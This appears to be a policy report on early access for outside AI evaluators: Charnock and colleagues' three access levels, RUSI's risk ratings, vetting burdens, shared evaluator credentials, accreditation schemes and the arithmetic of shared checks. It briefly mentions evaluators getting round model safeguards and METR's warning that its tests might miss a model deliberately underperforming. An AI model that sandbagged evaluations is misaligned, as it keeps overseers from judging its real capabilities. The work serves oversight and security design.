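"Early access" can range from a chat window to a full view of a model's internal workings. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to make such terms clearer. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

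| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Asking questions; reading answers and the model's written reasoning; using versions without safety training; switching filters off | Training the model further on the evaluator's own data; changing how it chooses words; seeing the probability of each word | Viewing and changing its internal activity; training it towards a goal the evaluator sets; inspecting the filters directly |
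| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), topics in the training data, safety measures, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods and tool settings | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, the settings at which filters step in |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

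Deeper access can reveal problems that are hard to find by asking questions alone. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 500 attempts. An evaluator with AL1 who asks 100 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. With AL2, she could use the word probabilities to estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Evaluators sometimes get less than AL1 access. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's full access to the inside of a closed model. They relied on public reports, so private arrangements may have gone further.

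### Matching the checks to the access

Neither Charnock and colleagues nor Hurel and colleagues assign a set of checks to each level. But the safeguards they recommend, and the risks they describe, suggest a rough progression:

- **AL1:** proof of identity, a non-disclosure agreement, an account that expires automatically, and a log of what the evaluator does.
- **AL2:** a check on the evaluator's own computers as well, because her training data and any weaknesses she finds could help attackers if they leaked.
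- **AL3:** screening of her staff as well, with the work done on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

Not every risk grows with depth of access, so it would be a mistake to apply this progression mechanically. Hurel and colleagues rated several kinds of access against several risks, using research, reported incidents and expert opinion. They call their ratings indicative.

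| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Viewing the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Even when evaluators can only ask a model questions, there is a high risk that someone will get round its safeguards. AL1 can also include a version of the model with no safety training, which might help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack. The level describes only how far an evaluator can see into the model, so a developer should check her purpose and background more carefully when the model is dangerous, even if she only wants to ask it questions.

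Developers can make deep access safer by letting evaluators study a model's internals through an interface, without giving them a copy that could leak. When Meta instead gave copies of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could no longer revoke access. However, Charnock and colleagues expect that some of the privacy technology behind controlled interfaces will need to become more efficient before developers can use it reliably at scale.

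People can also disagree about what the levels mean. Hurel and colleagues adopted the AL1 to AL3 scale but put a model's raw written reasoning and its system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. "Cleared for AL1" could therefore be as ambiguous between developers as "restricted" is between data archives. A useful record would list what the evaluator could see and do, and give the level only as a summary.

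### RUSI's taskforce

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a RUSI taskforce on secure access to advanced AI. Between October and December 2025, the taskforce held three online workshops on the risks of outside evaluation, how they vary with the type of access, and how to reduce them. Participants came from AI developers, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society. In total, 39 experts contributed, including those consulted separately. Taskforce members and other specialists reviewed drafts before RUSI published the report in May 2026.

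The report concludes that there was no shared international standard for giving third parties access to the most advanced models. Decisions were ad hoc, security expectations were inconsistent, and organisations used different words for the same kinds of access. This is good evidence because the workshops included both people who grant access and people who receive it. But the taskforce did not publish a comparison of actual agreements, so it is hard to tell how much developers' terms differ.

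Google supported the project, and the report states that its views are not necessarily Google's. Google decides who may test its models, so it has an interest in how people think about access. The report does concentrate on the dangers evaluators might create, such as theft and leaks, though it also warns that too little access makes evaluations worse. The finding that access is ad hoc is unflattering to developers, so there is little reason to think Google's support produced it.

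The taskforce recommended that developers and evaluators share responsibility for screening evaluators' staff, and that evaluators have their security assessed before they get access. It did not specify what the screening should cover, who should do it, or how long the results should remain valid, so two developers could follow its advice and still put the biologist through separate checks.

### Changes since May 2026

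The main finding still seems to hold. On 29 May, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends how to design tests and is meant to inform emerging standards. In June, RUSI still described access as fragmented and ad hoc. OpenAI has since introduced the Daybreak tiers and required individual members to have physical security keys, but these rules apply only to its own programme. Accrediting testing firms or giving evaluators a credential might make access more consistent, but only if several developers accepted the accreditation or credential.

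The US government has become more involved. RUSI reports that an executive order in June set up a voluntary process for the government to see certain models before anyone else, and that the threshold for which models it covers is classified. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for every customer. Lawfare, a US legal publication, reported in October that access had returned on 1 July.

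If the biologist were British, the order would have barred her no matter how many developers had already vetted her. A record of her nationality would only help a developer apply the rule faster. NIH similarly bars geneticists at institutions in countries of concern, even if they are well vetted.

### How often developers vet the same evaluator

Apollo Research has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least two developers have had to decide whether to trust it. Neither Charnock and colleagues nor Hurel and colleagues report whether one developer relied on the other's checks, how often evaluators go through vetting, or how much of a burden it is. Repeated vetting is plausibly a burden, since Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would let developers and evaluators spend less time negotiating terms.

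There is some evidence that OpenAI checks professional users more than once. Individuals can lose their Daybreak approval if they turn off the required security settings, and they then have to verify their identity and apply again. OpenAI also withdrew access from some Daybreak Blue users after correcting an error in its verification process, and told them to reapply. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

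One security specialist described the result in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. The specialist had had access since April, but the account's work email did not qualify for the new security settings. On OpenAI's advice, the specialist opened a personal account and passed the identity check, but OpenAI's system still refused access. This is one user's complaint, so it shows only that repeated vetting can go wrong.

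Vetting may be a small burden for large evaluation organisations, which work with only a few developers and may not need to repeat the process for each model once they have an agreement. A credential might help newcomers and independent researchers more, because they have no such agreements.

The delay caused by vetting could matter more than the staff time it takes. If an evaluator has five working days to test a model and spends two of them waiting for her account, she loses 40% of her testing time. She would lose none if the developer vetted her and the same wait passed before the test period began. Dated records of each developer's requests and approvals would show which case is more common.

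## Designing a shared credential for AI evaluators

Nobody seems to use a shared credential for AI evaluators yet, so the example below is invented, including its companies and dates.

The biologist works for Larkfield, a small firm that tests AI models. A developer called Alder hires Larkfield to find out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a dangerous virus. She needs AL2 access, which would let her train the model further as well as prompt it. Her credential contains four signed statements, each in the style of a GA4GH visa.

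| Statement | What it records | Who stands behind it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | She works at Larkfield as a biosecurity tester | Larkfield's staff database | After 24 hours, but Larkfield replaces it daily while she works there |
| Evaluator status | She has proved her identity and passed an assessment in testing models for biological risks | The body that assessed her | After one year |
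| Accepted terms | She has accepted version 1 of a common set of rules on confidentiality and on disclosing findings | The biologist herself | When version 2 comes out |
| Access grant | Alder allows her AL2 access to one model for 21 days from 1 March 2027 | Alder | At the end of 21 March |

The grant is valid only with a current employment statement. If she leaves Larkfield on 10 March, the firm stops issuing new statements and the last one expires the next day. Alder's software then refuses her, although the grant has more than ten days to run. Without the employment requirement, Alder would depend on someone at Larkfield remembering to call.

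Alder should also list exactly what she may do with the model, because the label "AL2" does not quite fit this three-week grant. AL2 calls for at least 20 working days, and three weeks is 15.

### What a second developer could reuse

In April, a rival developer called Birch asks Larkfield to run similar tests.

| Statement | What Birch could reuse | What Birch must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The fact that she works at Larkfield | Whether it trusts Larkfield and its computers |
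| Evaluator status | The identity check and the assessment | Whether the assessment covers the tests it wants |
| Accepted terms | Her acceptance, if Birch uses the same version | What to add for its own model |
| Access grant | Very little | Which model she may test, how deeply and for how long |

The accepted terms might save the most time, but they are the hardest part to create. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and evaluators usually negotiate a separate confidential contract for each assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum has written a baseline standard for such agreements, AEF-1, which covers evaluators' conflicts of interest, limits on what they may publish, and their freedom to choose their own methods. If Alder and Birch both started from that baseline, their lawyers would need to negotiate only the additions. But if Birch insists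 on its own contract, having accepted the common terms won't help the biologist there.

Alder's grant shows Birch only that Alder let the researcher in, before she had done any work. A statement from Alder after the tests, confirming that it had found no breach, would be a better reference.

Even showing the grant would reveal to a competitor that Alder had an unreleased model in testing in March. Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes do not even disclose who their evaluators are. The biologist should therefore be able to leave the grant out, and Birch should not hold the omission against her.

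### The KYR-Bio prototype

The closest thing to a working version comes from biosecurity. Chew (2026), in *Know Your Researcher Bio*, describes KYR-Bio, a prototype from a hackathon in April 2026. It would let a biologist use one approval at three kinds of service: an AI tool for biology, a shop that makes DNA to order, and a benchtop machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. It works as follows:

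1. The researcher submits her identity, her organisation, her intended use and supporting evidence.
2. A human reviewer decides, and may approve only some of the uses she asked for.
3. The issuer signs a credential that lists the approved uses, a trust tier and an expiry date. She keeps it in a digital wallet in her browser.
4. When she visits a service, the service sends a one-time challenge that only the credential's holder can answer. It checks the answer, the signature, the issuer, the expiry date, whether the issuer has revoked the credential, and whether this use is on the list.
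5. The service then applies its own rules, and allows the request, refuses it or passes it to a person.

Because of the challenge, a thief who copied the biologist's credential would also need her key to use it. The challenge would not stop her from lending the key to a colleague.

KYR-Bio also ends access quickly. A service must have a list of revoked credentials no more than five minutes old, and it refuses everyone if it cannot get one. This is much faster than the hourly polling GA4GH allows, but it carries the same risk from outages as very short-lived visas.

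The prototype reached the expected outcome for all eight invented applicants and gave the right answer in all 22 verification cases, which included revoked credentials, credentials presented by the wrong person and replayed challenges. A scan of 36 log entries found no private material, such as DNA sequences or reviewers' notes. Chew describes these as checks of the workflow, since they do not show that a reviewer would judge real applicants correctly. The verification tests also simulated the holder's answer, so they did not fully test the defence against theft.

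KYR-Bio gives services the same reason code for suspended and revoked credentials, which would matter to evaluators. If Larkfield reported the biologist's laptop stolen and the issuer suspended her credential as a precaution, Birch could not tell the suspension from a revocation for misconduct. Separate codes would let services distinguish the two.

A harder problem is that the service receives little information about the researcher. KYR-Bio gives it a pseudonym, the approved uses, the trust tier and a few other details, while the evidence stays with the issuer. This protects the researcher's privacy, but an AI developer about to share an unreleased model may want to know exactly who checked what. The developer would need to trust the issuer a great deal to accept less detail.

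The prototype assumes one trusted issuer. Chew leaves open who should have the authority to issue credentials, how appeals would work, what happens if someone breaks into the issuer's systems, and what a service should do when two countries' rules conflict.

### Vetting by institutions in three tiers

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a different system for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. They borrow from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to identify its clients and watch for suspicious transactions. Their system has three tiers:

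- **Institutional vouching.** A researcher applies through her university, company or laboratory. It confirms who she is and that her purpose is legitimate, and takes responsibility for vetting her. The company that runs the AI tool keeps a list of institutions whose word it accepts.
- **Output screening.** Software compares the tool's designs with known pathogens and flags close matches for review.
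- **Behaviour monitoring.** The company looks for patterns over time that do not fit the researcher's stated purpose.

Feldman and colleagues give the example of a flu vaccine developer whose designs resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would see that this fits her project and let her continue. The same designs from someone who had said he was studying mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer investigation.

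An evaluator's ordinary work would constantly set off these alarms, because Alder is paying the biologist to look for dangerous answers. Monitoring could still help if the reviewer had the biologist's test plan. It might show, for instance, that she was copying out results on a subject the plan didn't cover. But Alder would have to supply the plan, since no general credential could include it.

The first tier is more useful here. An institution could sponsor a researcher it does not employ, and it would lose standing with AI companies if she misused her access. This would give independent researchers a way to get access, though a university has little to gain from taking that risk for a stranger.

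The proposed design has not been trialled. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot control models that anyone can download, and that a government could set up a front institution to vouch for its agents. It would also be difficult to catch a genuine employee who misused a tool slowly and carefully. They let each AI company set its own criteria for trusting an institution, so a university on Alder's list might not be on Birch's.

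### What Singapore and CREST certify

Two organisations began accrediting firms that test AI systems in 2026. One is the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, which runs the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported the programme's announcement in May. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reported that the first five firms received accreditation on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

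CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies, launched its Security Testing of AI standard on 25 August. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) describes the standard as a way for buyers to judge whether a company has the expertise to test AI systems.

| | AI Tester Accreditation Programme | CREST Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Firms that sell technical testing of generative AI applications | Cybersecurity providers, whether or not they are CREST members |
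| What assessors examine | Specific testing services, track record, finances and capacity | Expertise, methods, governance, quality controls, tools and evidence for findings |
| Special requirement | A commitment to business activity in Singapore | CREST's Penetration Testing Accreditation, or an application for it at the same time |
| What it covers | Only the testing skills the firm has demonstrated | Security of the whole system, including data sources, tools and connected software |

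In AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the regulator's chief executive explained that a firm accredited under the Singapore scheme is not necessarily able to test every type of AI system. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* adds that accreditation does not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe. Accreditation lasts 12 months. It is free, which should make it easier for small firms to apply.

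CREST's label is easier to misread because the organisation has two similar AI accreditations. Simpson (2026) announced the earlier one for CREST in July and explained that it covers how a company uses AI in its own security work. Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* reports on the first companies to receive it. The credential should name the standard, because a company could hold this earlier accreditation without having shown that it can test an AI model, and a record that said only "CREST accredited for AI" would mislead Alder.

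Both schemes are mainly meant to help businesses hire someone to test the AI systems they use. Singapore's published criteria do not mention background checks on staff or the protection of an unreleased model, and published descriptions of CREST's standard do not mention knowledge of biology. Alder could use either as evidence that Larkfield is a competent testing firm, but it would still have to ask about biosecurity.

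### Linking a person to an accredited firm

Alder can use a firm's accreditation only if it can tell that the biologist works there. The employment statement links her to the accredited firm if it identifies Larkfield by the same unique name or number as the accreditor does. Alder could then make her grant conditional on a current employment statement from Larkfield and a current accreditation of Larkfield for the right kind of test.

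Both conditions should be in the grant itself, because GA4GH does not let an employment statement that has its own conditions satisfy a condition in another visa. If nobody renews Larkfield's accreditation before it expires on 12 March, the biologist loses access that day, even though she has done nothing wrong and the grant has nine days left.

Alder cannot conclude from Larkfield's accreditation that every employee there is competent. Alder also needs a rule for subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited people take limited roles in an assessment, such as technical analysis, with a lead assessor responsible for the whole assessment.

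They also suggest accrediting organisations partly on the basis of their credentialed staff, which would create a dependency in the other direction. If Larkfield's only two qualified biosecurity testers left in the same month, its accreditation could remain valid for most of a year with nobody there to do the work. The accreditor should require Larkfield to report such a loss, and should suspend the biosecurity part of its accreditation until it hires a replacement.

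Certificates for individuals already exist. CREST certifies people in penetration testing and related skills, and ISTQB, an international board for software testing qualifications, has updated its syllabus for people who test AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, describes a general certificate for AI practitioners that is accredited under an international standard for certifying people. These certificates could support the statement of evaluator status, but they mainly cover skill, so they would be of little help in deciding whether it is safe to give someone a model with its safeguards removed.

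### Choosing an issuer

The employer should issue the employment statement and the developer should issue the grant, since each knows the relevant facts first-hand. It is less obvious who should confirm evaluator status.

| Possible issuer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Its government can make background checks that private bodies cannot | It answers to one government and needs developers' cooperation for its own tests |
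| Evaluators' association | Its members understand the work | They would be judging colleagues and competitors |
| Industry body | Developers would probably accept its decisions | Developers would control who may test them |
| Accreditor | It can assess everyone against a published standard | Standards for testing AI are new and may soon be out of date |

An institute's credential might be hard to use abroad. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The members could in principle agree to recognise each other's checks, but the network now focuses on the science of evaluation, and doing so would be a new kind of work for it.

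An evaluators' association would have to prove that its members judge applicants fairly. Larkfield's competitors might reject a newcomer to protect their business, or approve a weak applicant in the hope of the same leniency later. The AI Evaluator Forum is the natural candidate for this role, but it may not be ready. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, a page from a research training programme, lists a strategy for the forum's expansion and governance as a possible project for trainees.

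The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has published an overview of how its members arrange outside assessments. A credential issued by the Forum would solve the problem of acceptance at once, but it would also let developers decide together who counts as a qualified critic, which is worse for the biologist than each developer deciding alone.

An accreditor independent of both sides is the best choice to grant evaluator status. In the UK, the obvious body would be the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). ICAEW, an accountancy body, describes a government plan under which UKAS could assess AI assurance firms for competence, impartiality and consistency. According to Burges Salmon, a British law firm, no existing AI assurance certificate has UKAS accreditation.

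Brundage and colleagues want a more powerful body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. An AI version would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who did it badly. Several governments could appoint its board, and many members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. A separate accreditation programme would have a basic tier and specialist endorsements, including one in biosecurity.

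This would probably produce the most trustworthy credential, but it needs new laws, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that those could take time. As a smaller start, an existing accreditor could assess evaluators, with two or three developers agreeing in advance to accept the results. Without that agreement, the credential could end up like ICPSR's Researcher Passport, which no outside archive appears to rely on for vetting.

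### Why a developer might refuse

Alder's lawyers would probably ask first who pays if something goes wrong. If the biologist leaked a way around the model's safeguards, the damage could far exceed Larkfield's assets, and the accreditor would not want to pay for it. Feldman and colleagues argue that vouching reduces an AI company's exposure because the company can trace misuse to a person and an institution. Tracing misuse helps to find the culprit, but it does not compensate anyone.

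A credential alone cannot resolve the objection about liability. Larkfield would still need a contract with Alder and probably insurance. The accreditor could accept responsibility for a narrower failure, such as recording an identity check that it never made. Alder would then be at least as well protected as it is now, so it would have little reason, on liability grounds, to repeat the identity check as well as keep the contract.

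Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators usually have much less money than developers, and may turn down work on the most dangerous systems for fear of a lawsuit. They recommend legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, as long as someone is still responsible for any harm.

Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty, because the biologist will work for Alder in March and its rival in April, and she cannot forget what she learned at Alder. Burges Salmon reports that companies may withhold information from assessors for confidentiality or security reasons, or because they do not realise what assessors need.

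Companies in other industries share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers under strict rules, as Brundage and colleagues note. Alder could likewise show its most sensitive documents to one or two people on its own premises, and require a gap before they work for a competitor. These rules concern what an evaluator sees and where she works next, so Alder could still accept somebody else's check of her identity and skills.

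The protection should also be mutual. Evaluators, including those who wrote AEF-1, need to keep their test questions secret because a developer could train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on evaluators' questions and results without consent. The common terms in the biologist's credential could include the developer's matching promise.

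Whether an evaluator has a conflict of interest depends on the developer. A biologist who owns shares in one developer has a reason to go easy on it and perhaps to be hard on its competitors, so a statement that she has "no conflicts" could be true at one company and false at another. The credential should record the facts, such as shareholdings, recent employers and major clients, and let each developer apply its own rules.

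Strict independence rules could exclude almost every evaluator. Brundage and colleagues mention that auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. If Larkfield had five clients that paid equal fees, each would provide 20%. There are few leading AI developers, so a specialist firm could stay under 10% only by finding a lot of other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. They also want lead auditors to own no shares directly in the company they assess, and other team members to disclose any they own.

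A credential can do less about nationality than about any other objection. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that in the US, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the US. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might produce controlled information, so a biologist from another country could need a government licence to do the work Alder hired her for. For some military technology, the US has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

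An accreditor cannot waive those rules, but it could save some of the work. Just Security recommends matching the checks to each person's level of access. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a check against official lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also have their ties to certain countries reviewed, and those who could copy a model or switch off its safeguards would face the strictest checks. Developers could apply the same levels to outside evaluators and accept one recent review at each level.

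KYR-Bio deliberately leaves out nationality because its reviewers are not allowed to use it as a signal. Nationality is poor evidence of whether someone is trustworthy, but a developer may still need to know it to comply with export rules. The best solution is a separate statement of nationality that the biologist releases only when an export rule applies.

The US government may also take part in the checks. Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies, including with vetting staff. It suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and give companies only a recommendation. That might be necessary for counterintelligence, but a biologist who received an unfavourable recommendation would have little chance of correcting any mistake behind it.

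### The power to choose critics

A developer may also want to decide who tests its models so that it can favour evaluators who are gentle or discreet, though it is unlikely to put this in writing. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (Longpre, 2024) describes researchers who feared losing their accounts, or their chance of a job at an AI company, if their tests broke the company's terms of service.

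Alder can legitimately refuse some qualified applicants. It has a limited number of staff who can support evaluators, and giving every qualified applicant a copy of an unreleased model would be reckless. A single refusal therefore does not prove that Alder is choosing evaluators unfairly.

A credential could make a pattern of refusals easier to see. KYR-Bio attaches a standard reason code to each decision, and developers could do the same with codes such as "no capacity", "export rule" or "conflict of interest". Suppose Birch told 20 accredited evaluators it had no capacity and then admitted five others, none of whom had ever criticised it. An oversight body that saw the codes could ask for an explanation. Birch could still choose the vaguest code, so the body would also need the power to inspect its records.

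Now suppose the biologist publishes a report showing that Birch's last model gave dangerous advice, and Birch declines to work with her again. Her credential proves who she is, that she is competent and that she accepts the usual terms, but it does not oblige Birch to give her access. Without a right of access, a credential mostly helps an unwelcome evaluator by ruling out doubts about her identity, competence or terms as excuses for refusing her.

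A shared credential becomes more valuable when somebody other than Birch chooses the evaluator. For example, it would help the European Commission find independent experts quickly for its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed European rules that describe the Commission's access in detail, including every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require assessments by accredited auditors before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. Birch would then have a financial reason to admit somebody with a credential, although it might still be able to choose which one.

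Evaluators who gain access to a model may still lack the information they need to test it well. The Future of Life Institute points to METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, for which METR reported having limited information about the model. METR warned that its tests might not detect a model that deliberately performed badly. METR was a welcome evaluator with a strong reputation, so better proof of identity would not have helped.

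An unwelcome evaluator could instead rely on a safe harbour when testing models that are already public. Longpre's version would protect anyone who tests only the permitted models, reports flaws through an agreed process, harms no users and respects their privacy.

A shared credential could leave outsiders worse off if developers began to require it. Singapore's scheme requires business activity in Singapore and sound finances, and CREST's requires a second accreditation. These requirements make sense for companies that sell services, but an academic working alone would not meet them. Developers that adopt a shared credential should keep another route open, such as sponsorship by an institution.

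### When a shared check fails

Suppose that an impostor applies to five developers, and that each has a 2% chance of wrongly admitting him. If they check him separately, the chance that at least one lets him in is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If all five rely on one equally good shared check, the chance that he gets into at least one falls to 2%. But if that check fails, he gets into all five. With separate checks, the chance that he gets into all five is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion.

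If five developers run separate checks, each with a 2% risk of a wrongful admission, the average number of wrongful admissions is 0.1. The average is the same if they share one check with a 2% risk of failure, because a failure produces five wrongful admissions. Sharing the check makes failure less likely but more damaging.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The impostor applies to all five developers. If he applies to only one, his chance is 2% either way.
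- The developers' mistakes are independent of each other.
- The shared check is exactly as accurate as each separate one.
- Developers admit everyone who passes, without any further check that might expose him.

The second assumption is the least realistic. If all five developers look up the impostor on the same fake company website, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case where they always succeed or fail together, separate checks carry the same risk as a shared one and cost five times as much.

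The last two assumptions are design choices, and changing them improves the result. One issuer could spend more on its check than any single developer would, or each developer could keep a small check of its own, such as a technical interview about the planned tests.

| Arrangement | At least one developer admits him | All five admit him | Average number of wrongful admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
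| Five separate checks | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion | 0.1 |
| One shared check | 2% | 2% | 0.1 |
| One better shared check, with a 0.5% error rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| One shared check at 2%, then an independent interview at each developer that catches half of impostors | 1.9% | 0.06% | 0.05 |

The interview hardly changes the chance that he gets access from at least one developer, but it makes him about 32 times less likely to get access from all of them. It would add little work, since each developer has to discuss the tests with the evaluator anyway.

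Which risk is worse depends on what the impostor wants. If he needs only one model with its safeguards removed to plan an attack, his first success does most of the damage, and a shared check is safer. If he wants to steal secrets from as many companies as possible, the failure of a shared check could be much worse than the failure of one company's check.

A shared check also means that one mistaken rejection can shut an honest evaluator out of every developer's models. Suppose each check wrongly rejects a genuine evaluator 5% of the time. With separate checks, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five developers turns the biologist away, but almost no chance that they all do. With a shared check, there is a 5% chance that she loses access to all five. Feldman and colleagues' plan for AI companies to share lists of excluded users would have a similar effect, since one company's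 mistake could lead the others to exclude her too. The plan leaves the appeals process to whoever runs the system, but a shared credential would need a fast one before it launched.

The 2% also covers only mistakes about one person. Anyone who stole the issuer's private key could create any number of false evaluators. Developers can limit the damage by asking the issuer to confirm each new evaluator through a separate channel before granting AL2 or AL3 access. They could also require that even a valid credential be accompanied by a grant they had signed themselves before it gives access to a model.
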